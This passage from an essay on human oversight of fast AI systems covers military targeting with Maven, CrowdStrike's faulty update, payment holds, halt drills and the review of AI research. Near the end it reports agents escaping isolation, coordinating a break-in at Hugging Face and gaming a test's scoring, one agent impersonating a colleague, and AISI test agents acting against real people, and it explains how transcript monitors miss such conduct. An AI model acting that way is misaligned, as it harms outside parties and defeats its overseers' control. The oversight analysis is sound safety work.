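Most of the additional deaths, about 35 of 54, came from the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

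The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5, is also uncertain. If the strikes are treated as independent, the rise is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

The rules for strikes also changed. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules began nine months before Maven arrived, so they applied during part of the "before" period and all of the "after" period. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes.

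The best test would compare strikes that used AI with similar ones that did not, but the Pentagon classifies the number of strikes Maven aided. Airwars (2026) reported that a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI. If that is true, the military cannot measure whether its software reduces civilian harm.

The Airwars figures therefore do not show that Maven caused more deaths. They weigh somewhat against the claim that AI makes war safer for civilians, because the claim's supporters have offered no comparable figures showing an improvement. Maven's designers also wanted more strikes, and built it to find more targets and speed up the process. If software halved the deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, more civilians would die.

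### Slower approval, better design or more checking

Some critics want the military to slow down. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson calls for a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control as AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

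A pause would work like a circuit breaker, but it needs a fast trigger. Cohen's sources say that within a week of the Minab strike, formal damage assessments pointed to US responsibility. At the campaign's average rate, the military would have carried out about 2,400 strikes in that time. A credible report of a destroyed school would be a faster trigger, though an opponent could set it off with false reports. Requiring a recent image of every fixed site before approval would avoid that problem and prevent some errors rather than respond to them.

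Michael Santoro, a management professor at Santa Clara University, takes nearly the opposite view in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Santoro argues that last-minute human overrides are least reliable in combat, where people are stressed and rushed and know no more than the software. When a patrol that has heard of a threat involving a white van sees one, for example, somebody has to balance the risk of missing an attacker against the risk of killing a family. Santoro wants commanders to set that balance in advance and build it into the system, while operators watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong.

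One objection is that combat is too unpredictable for rules set in advance. Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on a lot of data, one exhausted person will probably handle it badly too. The Vincennes incident supports this, but the Patriot inquiry shows that designers can also get the rules wrong, and that operators who trust the design may not notice.

The case for design is much weaker for planned strikes, because it assumes that the person approving a strike has very little time and no more information than the system. Neither had to be true at Minab, where a reviewer could have searched the internet. Kane and Chaudhry add that good design depends on testing, and that the Pentagon now requires its staff to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of release. They support faster adoption, but say the Pentagon has not accordingly expanded its capacity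 to evaluate models.

Some military officials argue that AI gives people more time for judgement. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Paul Damchik, an Army intelligence adviser, as saying that automated target recognition had taken "a huge burden" off analysts. The Air Force's deputy chief information officer said AI lets staff move from low-value work to tasks that need a person. Neither was talking specifically about approving strikes, and Damchik said that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today".

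Commanders can use the time AI saves to check targets more carefully or to prepare more of them. Suppose a team has 100 hours of staff time a day and each target takes 5 hours to prepare, so it can handle 20. If AI cuts the preparation to 15 minutes, the team can prepare the same 20 targets in 5 hours and spend nearly 5 hours checking each one, or it can prepare 400 and check none. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

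Since the Minab strike, Central Command has reportedly used more AI to check targets. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets.

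This is a sensible use of AI, because software can compare images of 1,000 sites in the time a person needs for a few. But Maven still cannot correct errors in the military's main databases, and the Pentagon has not said how many known errors the new checks catch. Some staff reportedly relied on Maven to find outdated intelligence before it had the tools to do so, and they may rely on it more now that it does. Central Command should therefore test the checks by planting schools and hospitals in practice target lists.

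### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Santoro's article treats it as still in force. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each use of force.

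The directive also calls for realistic testing and for clear ways to activate and deactivate a system. A weapon must finish its task within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further instructions. Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, both before development and before use, although the deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews in an urgent case.

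The defensive systems exempt from that senior review include supervised ones that protect bases or ships with people aboard against attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle one by one. Prior approval is impossible when there are only a few seconds to decide, and the exemption allows for that. But it also removes a layer of scrutiny from systems that depend especially on decisions made in advance, as the Patriot did in 2003.

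Like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the directive sets no minimum time for a human decision. It also applies to weapons, whereas Maven recommends targets to people who then order strikes with ordinary missiles. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select targets independently and that commanders make the decisions. A commander who approves a list of 1,000 targets in a day can therefore comply with the directive without looking closely at any of them. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the definition of autonomous weapons in UN talks leaves the same gap, because it covers only systems that both select and strike a target.

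## Ways to gain time for review

A car that pulls over and an exchange that halts trading both gain time in an emergency. Operators can also build extra time into ordinary work by making actions reversible, releasing changes in stages, holding risky actions until somebody has checked them, approving some actions in advance, or making review quicker. Each method has drawbacks and fails in some conditions.

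### Making actions reversible

An AI agent that clears old files can move them to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them immediately. A technician who would have had 40 seconds to stop a mistaken deletion then has 30 days to notice the mistake and put the files back. The company pays for the extra storage, and it may keep some data longer than it should.

Reversal has to work in practice. Ghanem would let security software disconnect a live server by itself only if the operator has tested an automatic way to restore it. Otherwise a person should approve each disconnection.

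Undoing an error also has to remain possible until somebody notices it, which can take a long time. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure appeared was 67% of the run. At those medians, an error in a ten-hour job would occur in the second hour and the failure would appear nearly seven hours later, so a backup that covers only the last hour would not help.

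Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Restoring an agent also does not undo its outside effects. In one example, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for information. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory would not have changed the account's name back. A restored agent may also repeat a payment it has already made, so the operator needs a record of every outside effect and a way to reverse each one.

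These figures are only a rough guide to agents that handle files or money. Most of the runs were attempts to answer benchmark questions, and an AI model did the labelling.

### The CrowdStrike outage

In a staged release, an operator sends a change to a small group of machines, watches what happens and then widens the group. This gives staff time to find faults while most users are still safe. On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once.

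CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of an attack. The program on each computer, known as a sensor, received two kinds of update:

| | Sensor software | Threat data |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Occasional | 10 to 12 updates a day |
| Automated checks before release | Yes | Yes |
| Trial on CrowdStrike's own computers | Yes | No |
| Release to early adopters first | Yes | No |
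| Customers could stay a version or two behind | Yes | No |

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the company designed the threat data to respond to new attacks at "operational speed". Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, also explained at a congressional hearing, published as the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), that CrowdStrike had not treated these updates as code, because they contained only configuration information. But bad data can also crash a computer if the program reading it cannot handle it.

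The fault was that the definition for one type of threat data listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed because the tests and earlier updates accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never read it. The update of 19 July required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read an input that did not exist. Because the sensor had access to the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

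CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals cancelled operations. One insurer put the losses at $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update just over an hour after releasing it. This protected computers that had not yet received the update, but it did not repair the ones that had crashed. Staff at first had to fix those by hand, and CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair three days later. About 99% of its sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

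Testing the update on a small number of machines first would have helped more than withdrawing it faster. If the crashes spread at a steady rate, the update crashed about 109,000 machines a minute, so even withdrawing it after ten minutes would have left more than a million broken. A one-hour trial on 8,500 machines would probably have limited the damage to those machines, because computers crashed soon after loading the file.

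This update probably did not need to go out so fast. Its purpose, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), was to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and a few hours' delay would probably have done little harm. CrowdStrike had chosen to release all its threat data at the same pace, although only some of it was urgent. The company also relied on a stress test in March, its automated checks and four earlier updates of the same type that had worked. Those updates were weak evidence that this one would work, since none of them had used the 21st input.

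CrowdStrike now tries new threat data on its own computers, then sends it to early adopters and finally to everyone else. It waits at each stage to collect data, and rolls the update back if there is a problem. Customers can delay or refuse an update. The company has also corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list.

Representative Eric Swalwell told the hearing that another security company, Symantec, had made similar changes after a faulty update crashed computers in 2007. Symantec began releasing updates gradually and built a way for computers to return to a working state by themselves. Automatic recovery would have been especially useful in 2024.

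### What staged release costs and misses

Customers who wait for an update go without the latest information about threats, as Meyers acknowledged. If trials delay each update by three hours, an attacker with a new technique has three more hours to use it against most customers. A company can keep a faster route for emergencies, but someone has to decide which updates qualify, or routine ones will use it too.

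Small trials also miss rare faults. If a fault affects a share p of machines, the chance that a trial on n machines shows it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For a fault that crashes one machine in 10,000, a trial on 8,500 machines has a 57% chance of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 machines. Larger trials do not help with faults that appear only in unusual conditions, such as the citywide power cut that overwhelmed Waymo's staff.

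Crashes are easy to spot, but a trial could finish without anyone realising that an update has made an AI system's medical advice slightly worse. To catch such a decline, the operator needs people to examine a sample of the answers at each stage, and each stage has to last long enough for them to do it.

### Holding suspicious payments

An operator can also hold risky actions in a queue until a person reviews them. UK banks needed a change in the law to hold payments for longer, but AI companies can adopt waiting periods voluntarily.

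UK banks normally have to deliver a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the law has let them take up to 72 hours more, according to HM Treasury. The change was meant to address authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending money. The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out the conditions for delaying a payment.

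Suppose a customer orders a payment on a Monday. The bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer has committed fraud. An unusual payment is not enough by itself. If the bank has such grounds, it can hold the payment until the end of Friday while it contacts the customer, the police or the other bank. It must tell the customer about the delay, unless it suspects the customer too or the law forbids it. The bank must send the payment once it has established that the payment should go ahead, even if that is on Wednesday.

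Delaying a payment gives the bank time to investigate and can give the customer time to reconsider. Firms told the FCA that some victims trust the fraudster so much that they will respond to a refusal by paying through another bank. Talking to the customer may work better than blocking the payment, although the fraudster can use the delay to coach the victim.

Honest customers bear some of the losses from a delayed payment. The bank has to cover interest and late-payment charges that result from the delay, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. A shop may also assume that a customer has cancelled and keep the goods, then receive the money days later. A 2025 survey for the payments regulator, the PSR, found that people were willing to accept slightly slower payments for safety, but this does not show how they would feel about a four-day wait for a house deposit.

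Whether the delays reduce fraud is unknown. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026) found that losses from comparable scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. But it attributed much of the fall to a rule that makes banks reimburse victims, and did not assess the power to delay. The rule took effect only 23 days before that power, so their effects are hard to separate.

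Other figures seem to show the opposite. *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect* (Seers, 2026) reports that losses rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, using data from the industry body UK Finance. The PSR explains that UK Finance counts a loss when a bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counted it when the victim paid. The two analyses also used different starting years. Neither figure isolates the effect of holding payments. Banks could measure that effect by comparing payments that only just triggered a delay with similar payments that narrowly avoided one.

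### Approving a set of actions in advance

When an action cannot wait for review, a person can approve a limited set of actions beforehand. A company might let its file-clearing agent move up to 100 files an hour into the holding folder, bar it from the payroll records and require a person's approval for any permanent deletion. A manager can spend a week on those rules even though the agent applies them in milliseconds.

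*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a way to build this. Developers write a specification of what the agents may do, and separate software between the agents and their tools blocks anything else. Work pauses at set checkpoints until a person gives permission. The specification also limits how far the agents may change the application they run in. Because the blocking software is separate, the limits still hold when an agent ignores its instructions. Luo and Leon-Garcia have built a prototype of the main parts.

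Ghanem argues that people should always decide when to widen the set of permitted actions, and that the operator should record who made each decision. When there are many actions, Ghanem expects spot checks within firm limits to catch more errors than individual approval, because people who have to approve every action soon stop checking them. Nobody has tested this prediction directly, but it fits the research on automation bias.

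Advance approval depends on someone foreseeing what could go wrong. Actions that are harmless alone can add up to a disaster, as Knight's small orders did, and limits can become outdated. An attacker can also exploit the permitted actions. If security software is allowed to block any address that sends suspicious traffic, someone who can fake traffic from a customer's address can get that customer blocked. Making blocks expire quickly limits the damage, but the attacker can repeat the attack.

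### Making the review quicker

Better evidence shortens the time a reviewer needs to understand a problem. The technician facing the runaway deletion needed 60 seconds, 30 of them to work out which job was responsible. If the alert had named the job and the folder, that step might have taken 5 seconds. The total would then have been 35 seconds, just inside the 40-second window.

Software could save reviewers from reading a whole log by showing an agent's claim next to the observation that contradicts it. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. But the software may leave out the fact the reviewer most needs, and a reviewer in a hurry is unlikely to look for it.

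An AI system can also do the first review. It can read an output in seconds, clear the easy cases and pass the rest to people. The share of human time saved is smaller than the share of cases cleared, because the remaining cases are harder. At the company with 3,000 outputs a day and 120 hours of reviewer time, an AI reviewer that clears 70% leaves 900 for people to check. At 6 minutes each, these take 90 hours, which the reviewers can manage. If the hard cases take 10 minutes each, they need 150 hours, and the backlog returns.

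An automated reviewer may also share the errors of the system it checks. CrowdStrike's automated check passed the faulty update because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21 inputs. AI systems trained on similar data can have the same blind spots for less obvious reasons.

Ghanem proposes a way to measure the problem:

shared-error ratio = reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors ÷ its miss rate on errors planted independently

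A ratio of 1 means that the system and the reviewer fail independently. Suppose 5% of a system's outputs contain an error, and the reviewer misses 10% of planted errors. If it misses the system's own errors at the same rate, 0.5% of outputs will contain an undetected error. If it misses 40% of them, the ratio is 4 and 2% of outputs will contain an undetected error.

Using a mixture of AI systems reduces the overlap in blind spots but does not remove it. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written programs cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Conventional checking tools, such as programs that detect memory faults, do not share an AI system's blind spots, but they find only the kinds of fault their makers anticipated.

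### Halt drills and planted faults

An operator can find out by experiment whether its reviewers really have enough time. These tests are based on Ghanem's list of conditions for effective oversight:

| Test | What to measure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Halt drill | Time taken to stop the system | It exceeds the time before serious harm |
| Planted faults | Share of faults that reviewers catch | The share falls over time |
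| Review timing | Median review time and length of the queue | Reviews use up most of the decision window |
| Override count | How often reviewers reject an output | They almost never do, although the system is known to make errors |

In a halt drill, staff get a realistic alert and have to stop a copy of the system. The clock should run from the first sign of trouble until the system's last action ends, including any action already sent out when somebody pressed the stop button. Some drills should happen at night and without warning, since real failures do.

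A few successful drills are weak evidence that staff can reliably stop the system in time. If they succeed in all of ten drills, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 5% would take 59 successes in a row. Most operators will not run that many drills, but they can learn a lot from the recorded times. Ten halts that each took a quarter of the available window are much more reassuring than ten that finished just before the window closed. For the same reason, the operator should look at the slowest reviews as well as the median.

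Planted faults have to resemble the mistakes the system actually makes, or reviewers will seem better at catching mistakes than they are. They should also cover cases that have not yet come up in normal use. CrowdStrike's original tests never required a particular value for the 21st input. Its new tests require one for every input, which would have exposed the fault before any customer received the update.

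## Whether slow tasks such as research can really be reviewed

If people cannot check fast work in time, an operator could give its most capable AI systems only slow work. Mathematics, science and software research are obvious candidates, because their results can usually wait a week for review. People, or simpler systems under automatic limits, would handle emergency calls, trading and air defence.

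This plan is safe only if four things are true:

- the result can wait until somebody has checked it
- reviewers can tell whether it is right
- there are enough reviewers
- nothing harmful happens before the review.

AI companies already use their best systems heavily for research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. The plan would therefore mostly restrict other uses, and its safety would depend on how well people can review such work.

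### Results that can wait

Results in pure mathematics can be left longest for review. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* explains that the problem is whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. The answer has no clear practical value, so hardly anyone would be worse off if referees took a year to check the proof.

People may still object to waiting. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts withheld the material while they checked it, which caused a good deal of controversy. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) defended the check and proposed a short, fixed delay before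 release in such cases, but they thought physicists as a whole should set that policy. Until physicists do, the committee will release what it receives without delay.

Publishing unchecked mathematics usually does little damage, because it can be withdrawn. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October and has since retracted three because of a sign error. The retractions were embarrassing, but nobody had used the three papers to build anything.

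Other research leaves less time for review. If an AI system finds a serious fault in widely used software and writes a repair, a month spent reviewing the repair gives attackers another month to find the same fault. Research on AI itself could wait without hurting anyone, but a company may use a new result on the day it arrives to gain an advantage over competitors.

### What a proof checker can settle

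Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) states that a proof that passes is guaranteed to establish its statement, without anyone having to read the proof. Lean has had a bug that undermined this guarantee, but getting a kernel right is a much smaller task than getting thousands of separate proofs right.

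Somebody still has to check that the statement means what the mathematicians intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A careless author might write it in Lean for all "natural numbers". In Lean these include zero, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample and the statement is false.

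That slip would soon be discovered, because no proof of a false statement would pass. An error that makes a theorem weaker is harder to notice, since the weaker theorem may still have a valid proof. One of OpenAI's papers is about a certain kind of two-dimensional shape, but its Lean version omits the requirement that the shapes be two-dimensional, as Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeanReviewBench*. OpenAI acknowledges the omission in its notes.

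Xena estimates that for about 38 (13%) of the 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

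The Yang–Mills committee spent most of its effort on this question. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were still checking that the definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. By 25 November they had concluded that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It took five leading experts up to a month to establish what result the valid proof had shown. They succeeded, and the delay hurt nobody, so this is a good example of research that people can review.

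Checking a theorem's statement takes far less work than reading its proof. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, took eleven days to complete a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that is about fourteen million lines long, more than anyone will read. For another theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but only about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. At a minute a line, an expert could read these in about 93 hours, or roughly three weeks of concentrated work.

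It is unclear whether anyone will do so. Xena knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the code's definitions of the 26 "sporadic" groups, a central part of the theorem. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is reasonable evidence, but it cannot rule out a mistake that only weakens the theorem. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) calls this problem the "semantic gap" and argues that producing proofs is not enough to give mathematicians formal work they can trust and reuse.

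AI systems can help compare statements, but they are not yet reliable enough to do it alone. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 pairs of ordinary and Lean statements from 18 projects and asked six AI models whether each pair matched. The best model was right 83% of the time. Judging by its published scores, it missed 18 of the 110 mismatches and wrongly rejected 16 of the 87 good matches. An AI model supplied the first set of reference answers and a person decided the uncertain cases, so the test may overlook mistakes that the models share.

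### Research without a proof checker

Most research has no equivalent of Lean, so people have to judge the work themselves, and they may not understand it well enough. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies already report that their teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

Bad decisions about what to study could be harder to catch than errors in narrower tasks. In one of Pistillo and colleagues' hypothetical cases, an agent approves safety experiments that waste resources. If other agents ran each experiment perfectly, a reviewer who checked only the results would find nothing wrong.

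Mistakes in an experiment can also be invisible in the finished report. Suppose an agent tests a program that predicts which chemicals are poisonous, and reports that the program is right 95% of the time. A reviewer can check the arithmetic in minutes. But if the agent tested the program on chemicals used to train it, the reviewer will find out only by examining the data, which might take a day. It is even harder to notice that the agent never tried a better experiment.

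Reviewers of a long project also have to look at its early choices. Wang and colleagues studied failed agent runs, using an AI model to trace each fault to where it began. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had already labelled, the fault's traced origin came before the step they had marked as the decisive mistake. The two labels measure slightly different things, but the result suggests that a reviewer may correct a visible error and leave its cause in place.

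Slow work leaves time for a second team to repeat the analysis from the raw data, which is a much stronger check than reading the write-up. This can double the cost, so an operator would have to save it for important results. Using another AI model as the second team is cheaper but riskier, because it may make the same mistakes as the model that did the original work.

### Whether reviewers stay attentive

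People can have plenty of time and still miss faults. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to build short Python programs with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the supplied tests. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions. Participants decided when the work was ready to hand over.

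They fixed the hidden defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Nor had they simply skipped the checking:

| What participants did | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
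| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 28 |

The largest loss came from vague checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent whether its code was correct. In one task, the program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

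People who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who did not. They probably spent some of the extra time on the repair, so the figures don't prove that longer checks would have found more defects. Skill also seems to matter. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six.

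The tasks were short, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. Professional reviewers might well do better, but they would have to stay careful for years, and attention may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

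Agents that ask for permission can also cause "approval fatigue", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes as people approving so many requests that they stop looking at them closely. If a scientist oversees ten agents and each asks for permission five times an hour, the scientist has only 72 seconds for each request, even doing nothing else, although the project's deadline may be months away.

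Experienced developers cope by taking shortcuts. They treat an agent's plan as a faithful description of what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The same position paper applies Bainbridge's warning that people lose skills they don't practise to those who oversee agents. If a laboratory hands all its experiments to agents, in ten years it could have nobody left who can judge them. The evidence for lasting loss of skill is still early, but the laboratory could guard against it with little effort by having its scientists do some of the work themselves.

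### How much of the work people see

Research agents can produce more than even attentive reviewers have time to read. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person would need 3,500 to 4,500 years to read everything the agents generated. Nobody needs to, because a computer has checked the final proof. But if the agents had worked on a medical question instead, reviewers could not have relied on a proof checker and would have had to choose a small fraction of the output to read.

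AI companies mostly leave this reading to other AI systems. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week on the company's most-used internal platform, or one or two in every thousand. Software then filters these further, and people read about 50. At ten minutes each, reading all 100,000 would take about 560 people, each reading for six hours a day. A large company could afford that if it thought the reading was worthwhile. Reading every transcript, flagged or not, would take at least 280,000 people, so some automatic filtering is unavoidable.

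Fifty may be enough if the software picks the right ones, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate its AI summary and human review steps. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues, of the safety group Apollo Research, know of no published test of the human reviewers at either company.

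One proposal is for companies to plant faults throughout their agents' work and report how many get past both software and people. American regulators already require similar tests in other fields. Airport screeners are shown images of fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens, and medical laboratories must test samples whose results the examiner already knows.

Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to disclose their "time-to-review-and-patch", which is the sum of three delays:

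1. from an agent's action to the software's flag
2. from the flag to a person's review
3. from the review to a fix.

A government could tell from a sudden rise in this figure that the reviewers were overwhelmed. If one incident produced 5,000 flags and people kept reviewing 50 a week, the backlog would take nearly two years to clear. A company would presumably bring in more staff in an emergency, but they would need training first.

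The measure would be useful because it corresponds directly to the time budget. By itself, though, it would reward hurrying, since a reviewer who dismissed every flag in ten seconds would score very well. Companies should therefore always publish it alongside the results of the planted-fault test.

### Slow projects made of fast actions

A research project can take months while each action within it takes seconds. Agents run code, install software, move files and send requests to other computers. The project's latency tolerance is long, but the decision window for a harmful action may still be very short, as it was for the agent that deleted the wrong folder.

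The clearest example comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. This was research, and nobody needed the results urgently. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another began exchanging messages, and many of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI examining the incident for the evaluation group METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

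Even careful review of the test results afterwards could not have protected Hugging Face, but earlier review might have. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, and that the incident as OpenAI defined it lasted from 7 to 13 July. A person who read a sample of transcripts each evening would have had several chances to notice something odd. Anthropic says its staff almost always review a transcript within a week, which would be too slow for an incident of that length.

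Starting a review quickly doesn't help unless someone also stops the work promptly. In another incident that OpenAI disclosed, its monitoring software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI ended the run two and a half hours after that, so nearly 90% of the delay came after the review had begun. Stopping the run as soon as it was flagged could have avoided almost all of the delay, whereas better detection could have saved 15 minutes at most.

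### When visible reasoning becomes a poorer guide

Reviewers and monitoring software often rely on the reasoning a model writes before it acts. If an agent writes that it plans to look for the answer key, a reader can object before it does. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well this works before companies release new models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind that report, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

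One reason is that models now need to write less down. AISI tested models on mathematics problems without letting them show any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems any previously tested model had solved.

A model that can do 40 minutes' worth of thinking without writing it down can also make a fairly complicated decision without leaving a record, though this ability does not show that models are hiding harmful plans. Someone who reads the transcript a week later may see that the agent dropped an experiment and never learn why. That matters a great deal in research where reviewers judge a result partly by how the agent reached it, but hardly at all for a Lean proof, because the kernel checks the proof the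 same way however it was found.

### Which research passes, and what the rest would need

Only a narrow band of research meets all four conditions:

| Research task | Main weakness | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof, on a sealed computer | People may not check the statement | An expert reads the statement and its definitions before anyone relies on the proof |
| Proof in ordinary mathematical language | Too few referees | A cap on submissions, and Lean proofs of the crucial steps |
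| Data analysis or simulation, on copied data | Reports can hide poor choices | A second team repeats the important results |
| Laboratory experiments | Real materials can do harm at once | A person approves each procedure and each order of materials |
| Security research | Agents may attack real systems, and repairs may be urgent | A closed network, and a fast route for reviewing repairs |
| Research on AI systems | Hard to judge, enormous in volume and quick to take effect | Limits on what agents may change, and decisions reserved for people |

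Isolating the agents does the most to prevent harm before their work is reviewed. They would use copies of the data on computers without internet access, with fixed limits on spending and running time. Their results would leave through a single channel, where a person would check them. A mathematician's agents lose little under these conditions, because the operator can load the published literature onto the machine in advance.

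AISI gave the agents in one of its security tests internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used this access to act against real people, which was outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute then paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned the tests. It had resumed most of its testing by 1 October. The ability to pause is an advantage of slow work, since a hospital could not close its emergency department for weeks to improve its software.

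The operator also has to test that the isolation works, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated too. When software flags a run, the operator should stop the whole run, because an agent blocked from one action can try another. With only one or two flags per thousand transcripts, few runs would be stopped at any one time, provided that somebody restarted the harmless ones promptly. But if Anthropic stopped 100,000 runs a week and people looked at 50, nearly all the runs would stay stopped unless software could release them.

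Research on AI systems is the hardest case, because isolation does less to contain it. Its purpose is to change the company's own models, and a faulty or badly motivated agent could pass its defects on to its successor. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people supervising and approving the results. They suggest that each company publish a list of decisions that only people may take, such as starting a large training run, using a new model inside the company or weakening the monitoring of its agents. There are few such decisions, and they can wait. If training a model will take months, the company can first take a week for somebody to read the case for it.

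## Whether competitors would keep their best systems on slow tasks

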